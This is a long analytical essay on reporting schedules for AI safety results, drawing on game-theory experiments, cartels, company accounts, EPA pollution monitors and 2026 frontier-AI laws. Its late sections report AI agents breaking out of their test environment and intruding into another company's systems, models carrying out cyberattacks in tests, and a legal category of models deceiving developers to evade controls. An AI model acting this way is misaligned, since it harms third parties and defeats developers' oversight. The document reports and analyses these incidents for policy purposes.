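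The players also needed a workable rule for judging a bundle. The 1991 rule would not have worked here because it required matches expected to last more than 1,000 years. A threshold could work, but only if it was well chosen. For example, both players could cooperate until a block contained at least 37 downward steps out of 100, then defect for the rest of the match. With the experiment's payoffs and average match length, bad luck would end cooperation in about one block in 200, and each player would earn about 14.6 points a period. With a threshold of 30, bad luck would end cooperation in about one block in seven, and each player would earn less than 9 points a period, below the best they could do with live signals. With a threshold of 38, the threat would be too weak to deter even a single defection. These figures are calculated from the rules of the game, not taken from the paper's results,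 and nobody gave the students anything like them.

In two of the five versions, students could propose a rule by announcing before each block how often they would cooperate and which signal level would make them change their behaviour in the next block. The announcements weren't binding, but promised and actual cooperation had a correlation of 0.62. Pairs with both messages and live signals earned significantly more than 10 points each, exceeding the theoretical limit. Pairs with messages and delayed signals earned about 10, far below what the theory allowed. Being able to announce a threshold therefore wasn't enough to make bundling work. A rule that an expert had chosen and explained to both players might have done better, but no version of the experiment tested one.

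### How much weight the result can bear

The setting was very different from safety reporting. The players were students competing for small sums, and each was both judging and being judged. A regulator could spend weeks analysing six months of results, while these players judged 15 seconds of evidence in a game that lasted about two minutes. In another version, each period lasted a full second, and cooperation did not change significantly. This suggests the game's speed wasn't the main problem, but that version used live signals, so it doesn't show whether people would handle bundled signals better in a slower game.

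The estimate is also imprecise. Only six of the 19 sessions used delayed signals, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point fall in cooperation runs from about 3 to 17 points.

Evdokimov and Rahman presented the work at a conference in Paris, but it does not seem to have been published in a journal. The two economists' publication lists, RePEc's *Piotr Evdokimov* and EconPapers' *Details about David Rahman*, do not include a journal version. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. In 2019, researchers working on a closely related question still said that future experiments should vary how often information arrives.

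The most direct evidence available is one unreplicated conference paper, which tested bundling under conditions that in theory favoured it. This is not enough to establish that bundling generally harms cooperation, but a regulator should not assume that releasing results in blocks will by itself increase cooperation.

### Letting players act less often

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, who proposed that future experiment, also tested the other 1991 result, which concerns how long players must stick to a choice. In their *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (2019), pairs of students acted as firms that could each produce three or four units. Producing three counted as cooperation because it kept the price high for both firms. The price also varied randomly, so a low price could mean that the other firm had produced four units or that both had been unlucky.

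Firms could change their output every period, every second period or every third. In theory, the payoffs made cooperation sustainable only when firms could change output every second period. With changes every period, firms would punish each other too often over single noisy prices. With changes every third period, a firm would gain too much by cheating before the other could respond.

Without communication, the students cooperated 28, 24 and 23 per cent of the time in the fastest, middle and slowest versions, and the differences were not significant. When pairs could chat for two minutes before each match, the rates rose to 70, 74 and 66 per cent. With chat, the initial spell of mutual cooperation lasted an average of 5.9 periods in the middle version, compared with 2.9 in the fastest and 3.1 in the slowest.

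By chance, matches at the middle frequency were also longer. After adjusting for this, Bigoni and colleagues still found 11 to 13 percentage points more cooperation there than at the other two frequencies, but the initial spell was no longer significantly longer than in the fastest version. These results give some support to the theory about how often players can act, although communication had a much larger effect. They don't show whether delaying reports helps when players can still change their conduct.

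In their chats, players discussed being patient with bad prices in 19 per cent of conversations in the fastest version, where they received the least evidence before each decision, compared with 10 per cent in the middle version and 5 per cent in the slowest. One told a partner that any loss would be due to noise: "if you get a loss its the shock not me". In the fastest and middle versions, pairs that discussed patience also kept up their initial cooperation for longer, though they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

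### When people already forgive bad signals

Formal bundling adds less if an audience already waits for several bad signals before it punishes anyone. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) provides the clearest evidence that people do this. The experiment used the same prisoner's dilemma with three kinds of monitoring. In the first, players saw their partner's actual choices. In the second, both partners saw a signal about each player that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the third, each player saw only the signal about the other. Each match had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

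| | Actual choices | Shared noisy signals | Private noisy signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the last four matches | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation by players who had just cooperated and seen a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of players keeping a tally | 0% | 11% | 20% |

A lenient strategy is one that doesn't always punish a single bad signal. Noise did not reduce cooperation here, apparently because players became more forgiving when they knew a signal could be wrong. The estimated shares of strategies are uncertain, and the rise in leniency from 33 to 51 per cent is not statistically significant by itself. However, players were also significantly more lenient after a single bad signal under both kinds of noise. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that these changes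 in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise.

The players who kept a tally came closest to bundling the evidence themselves. They added one for each good signal and subtracted one for each bad signal, keeping the total between minus two and plus two, and cooperated unless it was negative. A tally pools evidence from several rounds, but unlike a bundled report, it lets the player react as soon as the total becomes negative.

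In this game, players can gain much more from cooperation by being slightly more forgiving. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that two players who stop cooperating for good after the first bad signal about either of them would keep only 37 per cent of the gains from full cooperation. By the same calculation, the players would keep about 80 per cent if they stopped only after two bad rounds in a row. A different reporting schedule could then recover at most the remaining 20 per cent.

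In theory, forgiveness can sustain less cooperation when the evidence is weaker and doesn't identify the defector. In Evdokimov and Rahman's game with live signals, the theoretical limit of 10 points each applies however lenient the players are, because a player who knows that the other will overlook a bad signal can take advantage of it. Players who could exchange messages exceeded that limit, possibly because many did not exploit their partners' leniency. A company under strong competitive pressure may be more likely to exploit it.

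Other experiments also find leniency, but not always through pooling. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied a game in which the computer sometimes changed players' choices at random. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication database records one repeat of the experiment, in 2016, as successful.

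Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, found that the strategy that best fitted their players' behaviour compared only the latest signal with a fixed threshold. When the signal was noisier, players required a worse reading before they punished, but they didn't combine evidence from several rounds. They shared one signal that didn't identify the defector, as in the 1991 theorem, whereas players in the later three-way comparison had separate signals about each person. Bundling should help most when the signal is shared and doesn't identify the defector, but this result suggests that people may not pool evidence by themselves in that case. Even so, at high noise levels Aoyagi and Fréchette's players earned more than the theoretical maximum.

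Noise can also make people less forgiving. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022), players had to infer what their partner had done from their own randomly varying payoffs and a rough indication of their partner's payoffs. Noise reduced cooperation, and more players either always defected or stopped cooperating for good at the first suspected defection. Evans and Sesmero suggest that some players defected because they feared missing a defection by their partner, and others because they hoped to hide their own. These players didn't have a signal with a known error rate, which may be why they were less forgiving than the players Aoyagi and colleagues studied. If so, an audience is more likely to be patient with a bad safety result when it knows how often careful developers produce one.

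Leniency can also cancel out the benefit of better evidence. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave one group of players ordinary noisy signals that were wrong 20 per cent of the time. In a second group, the two players' signals always matched if they had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that exactly one of them had defected. When only one player defected, the signals mismatched 68 per cent of the time. Players who punished only mismatches would never punish a pair that had cooperated, so in theory they could sustain full cooperation without losing any payoff to punishment. With ordinary signals, no equilibrium based on the shared record could sustain cooperation.

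More than half the players in the second group based their strategies on mismatches, yet that group cooperated no more than the first. Most of those players permanently stopped cooperating after one mismatch, which led to many punishments. Players with ordinary signals were more lenient. As in Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, an arrangement that in theory allowed much more cooperation did not produce it.

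Communication has had more consistent effects than any change in the signals. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018), some pairs could not talk, some could chat before the first round, and others could chat before every round. With noisy signals, cooperation started high but soon declined when players could chat only at the start, and stayed high when they could chat before every round. Talking also made players more lenient and forgiving, and when signals were private, many truthfully told their partners what they had seen. A developer that bundles its reports can still talk regularly with its audience, but they have less evidence to discuss between reports.

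## What other reporting systems show: cartels, company accounts and pollution monitors

The students in these experiments had at most a couple of hours to learn how to judge noisy evidence, and little money at stake, whereas cartels have had years to learn and large sums to lose. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree, usually in secret, to keep prices high, often by limiting how much each one sells. Keeping to the agreement counts as cooperation, since any member could earn more in the short run by selling extra. No regulator sets a cartel's reporting schedule, so its members can choose whichever one they think will hold the agreement together.

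### How often cartels compared sales

The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel that controlled much of American rail freight in the late nineteenth century, published weekly statistics so that its members could check on one another. Evdokimov and Rahman cite it as an institution that chose not to delay noisy information, which fits their laboratory results. Even with weekly figures, the railroads fought several price wars in the 1880s.

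Modern cartels often worked more slowly. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several that the European Commission prosecuted. Five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, ran one from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Each had an annual sales quota. Every month, each firm reported its sales to an employee of Ajinomoto, one of the five, who drew up a scorecard that the members received at their quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

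The five largest producers of citric acid did much the same over the same years. They reported their figures each month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who passed the figures back by telephone, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that exceeded its share in one year had to buy from the others in the next. In November 1991, for example, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tons from a rival. Members of the International Steel Agreement of 1926 also measured production every month, but a country paid its fine of four dollars a ton only if it exceeded its quota for the quarter.

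These cartels therefore measured often but settled up rarely, which looks like bundling. They also held together fairly well. Citric acid production stayed close to the cartel's plan. Harrington and Skrzypacz call the lysine agreement largely successful, even though Ajinomoto, the firm that kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors.

The two cartels are a poor test of the 1991 theorem, though. The theorem requires that nobody see the running record, but every firm knew its own sales, and in both cartels one member saw everyone's figures before the rest did. The main punishment was also targeted, so there was little loss from punishment for bundling to reduce.

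Some joint punishment probably remained, because the firms reported their own sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it reports selling. This works like a tax on sales and removes the incentive to undercut the agreed price, but it also gives each firm a reason to underreport its sales. To deter this, the firms make the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Even if every firm reports honestly, the cartel will then sometimes collapse because demand was weak.

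These mistaken collapses can wipe out much of the gain from collusion. Suppose customers' total purchases are equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 units a month, and that without a cartel firms would charge their costs plus a fixed margin. By the paper's formula, two very patient firms lose 20 per cent of the gain. Five firms, the number in the lysine cartel, lose 80 per cent, and six cannot sustain the scheme at all.

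Delay could help here. Harrington and Skrzypacz state that their scheme still works if firms exchange reports and payments only every few periods, provided it meets a condition they specify. For very patient firms, that condition is a third as demanding with quarterly reports on monthly sales as with monthly reports. A three-month block cuts the deterrence cost in the 1991 theorem by the same factor.

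We do not know whether real cartels delayed their reports for this reason. Harrington and Skrzypacz cite the 1991 paper as one possible explanation. They also suggest that cartels combined payments over time because fluctuations partly cancel out, leaving smaller transfers for the authorities to notice. Cartels may also have met only quarterly because every illegal meeting risked exposure, a reason for infrequent reporting that AI developers do not have.

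The sample is also skewed because it includes only cartels that lasted long enough to leave records and were then caught. Nobody has compared them with similar cartels that shared their figures at once, so we can't tell whether the delay helped them last.

### Why some cartels hid their members' figures

Competition authorities generally assume that prompt, detailed information helps cartels. In their 2010 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that coordination is easier where rivals can observe a firm's competitive moves "promptly and confidently". The European Commission, in its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, likewise treats recent figures for individual firms as riskier than old or aggregated ones.

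In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that the published prices had made it easier for the firms to avoid competing, because neither stronger demand nor a shortage of capacity seemed to explain the rise. This is encouraging evidence for using disclosure to help developers keep a safety promise. But the case compares publishing firms' prices with not publishing them, so it can't show whether publishing them six months late would have had a smaller effect.

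Yet some cartels kept their members' figures private. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) collected cases in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*. At Italian meetings of the cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, members passed round a calculator and each firm added its sales to the total. Each could then work out the size of the market and its own share without learning any rival's. Plasterboard producers sent their figures to an independent consultant, who returned only the total.

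The copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, moved to less detailed reporting. Its members at first supplied monthly or quarterly figures that one person compiled in a spreadsheet. From January 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only aggregates. They made this change as their cooperation was becoming closer and better organised, which is hard to explain if more detail always helps cooperation.

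Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation depends on each firm in these cartels keeping to its home territory. A firm could easily tell if a rival had entered its territory, so it didn't need detailed sales figures to catch a cheat. But those figures would help a firm decide when to cheat. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to a firm in future profits, and that raiding a rival's territory once would earn it 6 when demand there is strong and 2 when it is weak. If the firm can't tell which, and both are equally likely, a raid is worth 4 on average, so the firm stays at home. If a detailed report reveals that demand is strong, a raid is worth 6, so the firm cheats.

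The same reason explains why a developer shouldn't see the running record in the 1991 theorem. But the calculator permanently removed detail rather than delaying it, and this helped only because members could already see the kind of cheating that mattered most. Outsiders judging whether a developer ran its tests can seldom see that kind of cheating.

The statistical support is thin, as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge. In the survey they used, three of the four cartels that relied heavily on aggregate figures divided the market into home territories, as did ten of the other twenty. That difference could easily be chance, and the classifications are subjective. Firms may also simply be more willing to hand over their figures if their rivals won't see them.

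### Company accounts and short-termism

Listed companies publish accounts on a schedule, much as AI developers publish periodic risk reports, and governments have changed the required frequency several times. Most research on these changes is about whether frequent reports make managers short-sighted, which is a separate concern from mistaken punishment.

Gigler, Kanodia, Sapra and colleagues set out the argument formally in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (2014). In a simplified example, a manager can choose a slow project, which loses 2 in the first half of the year and earns 8 in the second, or a quick one, which earns 3 and then 1. The slow project earns more in total, 6 against 4. Investors see only the reported earnings, not which project the manager chose. If the company reports once a year, the slow project looks better and the manager has no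 reason to avoid it. If the company reports every half-year, the slow project looks like a failure in July. A manager who cares about the share price in July, perhaps because some shareholders plan to sell then, may choose the quick project.

In the model, frequent reports can also help by discouraging managers from starting projects that lose money overall, because the share price reacts sooner. Which effect is larger depends on the company and its shareholders, so the model does not imply that less frequent reporting is better in general.

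Between 1950 and 1970, American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports, at different times. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared changes in investment at companies that began to report more often with those at companies that did not. Investment fell substantially at the companies that began to report more often, and further tests suggested that short-sighted management was the most likely reason. The comparison controls for anything that affected all companies alike, such as a recession. It can't fully rule out other differences between the companies that changed their schedule and those that didn't, and investors in the 1950s had few other sources of information about a company between reports.

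From 2007, Britain required listed companies to issue statements between their half-yearly reports, and in 2014 it dropped the requirement. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on investment from either change. Most companies kept issuing quarterly reports after the requirement ended, and those that stopped lost some coverage from financial analysts.

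The British result is compatible with the American one. The British statements could be brief and descriptive, without full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers. The second change is also harder to interpret because companies could choose whether to stop. Managers who felt pressed by quarterly figures may have kept publishing them for fear of what investors would infer if they stopped. The two studies suggest that frequent reporting can reduce long-term investment, but that returning to less frequent reporting may not restore it.

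The United States may soon provide another test. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator, proposed letting public companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). One new form would replace three quarterly filings. Brady, Breheny and colleagues call this potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970 (*SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026). A company would choose its schedule once a year by ticking a box on its annual report, so it could not switch mid-year to avoid reporting a bad quarter.

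By August, people had filed more than 200,000 comments on the proposal, 99 per cent of them opposed, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page against the change. Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, wrote that no federal rule proposal had ever generated so much opposition. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute had warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients.

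Another objection is to letting companies choose how often they report. The United States had half-yearly reporting before, and Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that a system with more options may leave the market less standardised. Investors will find it harder to compare companies if some report every quarter and others every half-year. The same would be true of AI developers that chose their own reporting dates.

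In late November the change was still a proposal. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published on 24 November, criticised the SEC for overstating the benefits and understating the harms. The number of hostile comments shows how much investors value quarterly figures, but it is weak evidence of how the change would affect investment.

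The 1991 theorem gives little support to half-yearly accounts. Investors can punish a single company by selling its shares and buying another's, and they can respond to weak news with a small change in price. A half-yearly report that gives only six-month totals would lose detail as well as delay it. American companies must also disclose certain major events, such as a bankruptcy, on a separate form, generally within four business days, rather than wait for the next scheduled report.

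### Cleaner air on the days that count

The clearest evidence about measuring less often comes from air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air, and readings from monitoring stations determine whether each county meets them. A county that fails faces tighter rules for its factories and may lose federal highway money. By the EPA's 1993 figures, running a particle monitor cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and about $21,000 if it ran one day in six, so the agency let many stations use the cheaper schedule. It published the monitoring dates in advance.

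Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. He studied 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, all scheduled to monitor the air one day in six. The air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

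The six-day cycle doesn't match the working week or any natural cycle, so it is hard to think of another cause. Zou's further checks make one even less likely. He found no such pattern around stations that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When a station on the six-day schedule closed, the gap around it disappeared because the air on the days it would have run became as dirty as on the rest. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to the days in between.

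Local governments seem to have played a part. When they expect bad air, they issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in Zou's data, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. Zou has no direct evidence of what factories did, but large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production between days.

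The gap also varied with a county's recent pollution. It exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's average was above the annual limit and disappeared when the average was far below it. The legal test averages readings over three years, so it resembles a long block with a threshold at the end. Local agencies run the monitors and see the readings as they come in. Their behaviour looks much like coasting, with more effort when they were close to failing and less when they were safe.

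Satellites measure pollution less directly than ground stations do. Zou's images came from a single pass at about 10.30 a.m. and covered the whole column of air above an area ten kilometres across. This makes individual readings noisy, but the noise should be the same on monitored and unmonitored days, so it is unlikely to have created the gap between them.

The evidence is less clear on how much more often the EPA would have to measure. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant, at stations that ran one day in three. He suggested that doubling the frequency from one day in six might solve much of the problem, though he did find a response at one-day-in-three stations far from any daily monitor. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covered 1,187 stations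 from 2014 to 2020, later found that pollution was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days at one-day-in-three stations and about 4 per cent higher at daily stations when they were off. Its result for the one-day-in-six schedule that Zou had studied was inconclusive.

The two studies used different years and different measures of pollution. The inspectors' measure combined satellite data with readings from the ground stations, so its errors may differ between days when a station was running and days when it was not. Stations scheduled to run every day miss days because of breakdowns, maintenance or deliberate shutdowns, and any of these could be more common when the air is bad.

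Even so, 18 per cent of the stations with worse air when they were off would have gone from meeting the limit to breaking it if the inspectors' estimates of the unrecorded pollution had been included. The inspectors stressed that their results did not prove misconduct at any particular station. They recommended that the EPA stop distributing the schedule widely and use other data to screen for suspicious stations, and the agency agreed to both.

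Hiding the schedule from factories doesn't help if the local agency that knows it also wants to pass. A truly random schedule would be harder to game, in line with the theory of surprise inspections. But Zou notes that short-notice visits are difficult when staff must collect each filter by hand and send it to a laboratory. Many AI evaluations run automatically, so an outside evaluator could vary the dates more easily.

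Self-reported data can also have gaps because the people who run a monitor can switch it off when they expect bad readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested for this by using a local government's own pollution warnings as a sign that it expected bad air, then checking whether its monitors recorded less often on those days. An auditor could similarly check whether a developer's missing test results cluster around its most rushed product launches.

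### Late release, missing measurement and short-termism

Only the cartels provide evidence about late release, the change that the 1991 theorem covers. Some of them collected figures monthly, shared or settled them later, and sustained cooperation for years, but they differed in too many other ways to credit the delay. The calculator and the aggregate statistics concern lost detail, and the Danish concrete prices concern whether to publish at all.

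The pollution studies concern missing measurements. Polluters would have known which days would not be measured whether the EPA published each reading within the hour or a year later. These studies are the strongest evidence in this group, and they apply to a developer that runs fewer tests or runs them on dates it knows in advance. They are not evidence against testing continuously and publishing the complete results twice a year.

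The research on company accounts concerns short-termism, which can arise even if nobody is ever punished by mistake. Frequent reports encourage it by making slow, valuable work look bad before it produces results. A safety team judged every month by investors or the press might prefer tests with quick, presentable results to research that takes a year. Less frequent reports could relieve that pressure even if the developer sees all its own results, whereas the theorem's benefit disappears in that case.

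## What AI developers must report, and what the record shows

The reporting record for AI developers is much shorter than the decades of company accounts and pollution readings that researchers have studied. Developers have had to report on a legal schedule only since January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. All of these rules combine fast and slow reporting, giving governments and the public different information at different times.

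### The reporting calendar

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

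Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

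| Rule | What developers report | To whom | How soon | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Only in a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
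| California | Risk assessment of a new model | The public | By the day of release | Yes, in summary |
| California | Safety framework | The public | Yearly review; major changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only in a yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Only in a yearly anonymised summary, by 2029 |
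| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent audit | The state, on request | Yearly | A high-level summary within 30 days |
| EU code | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish |
| EU code | Risk report on the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Before release, then at least every six months | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
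| Anthropic's own policy | Risk report | The public | Every three to six months | Yes, with redactions |

The Illinois entries on incidents follow the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the version the governor signed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois also largely copy California's rules on new models, frameworks and internal-use summaries.

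Small differences in how a law defines the start of a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. California gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours after they decide that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't easily postpone the deadline by delaying its own decision.

California also lets a large developer replace the three-month interval for internal-use summaries with another reasonable interval if it tells the state in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to the change.

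The internal-use rule sets dates for reporting but not for testing. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that assessed nothing during a quarter might have nothing to summarise. How often a developer tests depends mainly on its own safety framework, which the law requires it to follow. If the framework allowed it, the developer could test less often than before and still send every summary on time.

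The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of incident. Companies that sign it agree to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The updates can fill gaps in the first notice, which will often be incomplete. The American laws let developers amend an incident report but set no dates for doing so.

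### What the public learns, and when

The incident rules come close to continuous disclosure for governments, but give the public a yearly bundle with most of the detail removed. If a developer in California discovers a critical safety incident on 10 January 2027, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 25 January. The public may have to wait for the state's summary in January 2028, which won't name the developer and may leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Incident notices and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them.

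This resembles the arrangement that the 1991 theorem requires in one respect, because each developer knows about only its own incidents and so cannot follow the industry's total during the year. It fits the theorem badly in two others. Bundling helps most with frequent, weak signals, whereas critical safety incidents should be rare and serious. The summary is also anonymous, which prevents targeted punishment.

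The public gets other evidence sooner, because a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases a new model, when customers decide whether to use it. This duty does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The quarterly summaries are confidential, so the public can learn about those models from a voluntary report, a leak or an accident.

The Illinois audit will add evidence from someone other than the developer. The engrossed bill barred developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the findings, which is the protection prescribed in models of private evaluation. It also required them to publish a redacted copy of the whole audit report. The enacted law kept the timing but reduced the detail developers must disclose. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*,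 they must publish only a high-level summary and give the state the report itself if the state requests it.

Fines for breaking these rules are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Even if every missing report came to light, a $1 million fine would deter a company from withholding a report only if publishing it would cost less than that in lost business. A larger deterrent would have to come from stricter rules or from customers and investors, who can react only to what they learn.

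### Intrusions that the law did not cover

The first well-known test of SB 53 depended on the law's definitions rather than its deadlines. OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment the company was running them in and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported on 9 September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that California said this did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

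The threshold is high. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
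- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An intrusion into another company's computers that injures nobody and does modest damage meets none of the first three descriptions, even if it raises alarm about the developer's safeguards. It might meet the fourth, but only if the model also deceived its developer.

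New York's law and the engrossed Illinois bill have the same four categories, so the government would not have learned of an incident like this any sooner under their 72-hour deadline than under California's 15-day one. The EU code comes closer to covering such an incident because its five-day deadline applies to cyberattacks that lead to a serious breach, but it is less clear how the code applies to a model still in testing.

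Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. On 22 August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company had opposed the law before its models' intrusion. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to want rules that bind its rivals too, but the request could equally have been an attempt to repair OpenAI's reputation.

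Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) dates the disclosure to June. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, led a public demand for more information. His office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including which events it had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public.

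The letter also shows that a count of incidents means little on its own. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Casar asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether that rate is better or worse than a careful developer's. They therefore can't work out the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and getting the same information sooner wouldn't have let them.

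SB 53's supporters did not expect the first version to be complete. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy while governments are still unsure what to require. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. John Bailey (*Regulating the Frontier*, AEI, 2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

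### Anthropic's first two risk reports

Anthropic has voluntarily published the longest public series of periodic risk reports so far, with only two reports. The first came out in February 2026, under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second, came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. The two came out about six months apart, at the long end of the three to six months the company had promised.

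The 186-page August report contained plenty of bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it by the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, notes that two of the four threat ratings got worse, although neither rose above "low". Anthropic raised one of them from "very low" to "low", the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, would cause harm in a high-stakes setting. SC Media reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. California's rule on new models would not have required Anthropic to disclose it publicly.

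The other worsened rating concerned chemical and biological weapons. The report revealed that Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous requests had been off for some contractors for eleven months. About 133 million chats took place in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, as the cybersecurity blog points out, and it has since lowered its assessment of the earlier period.

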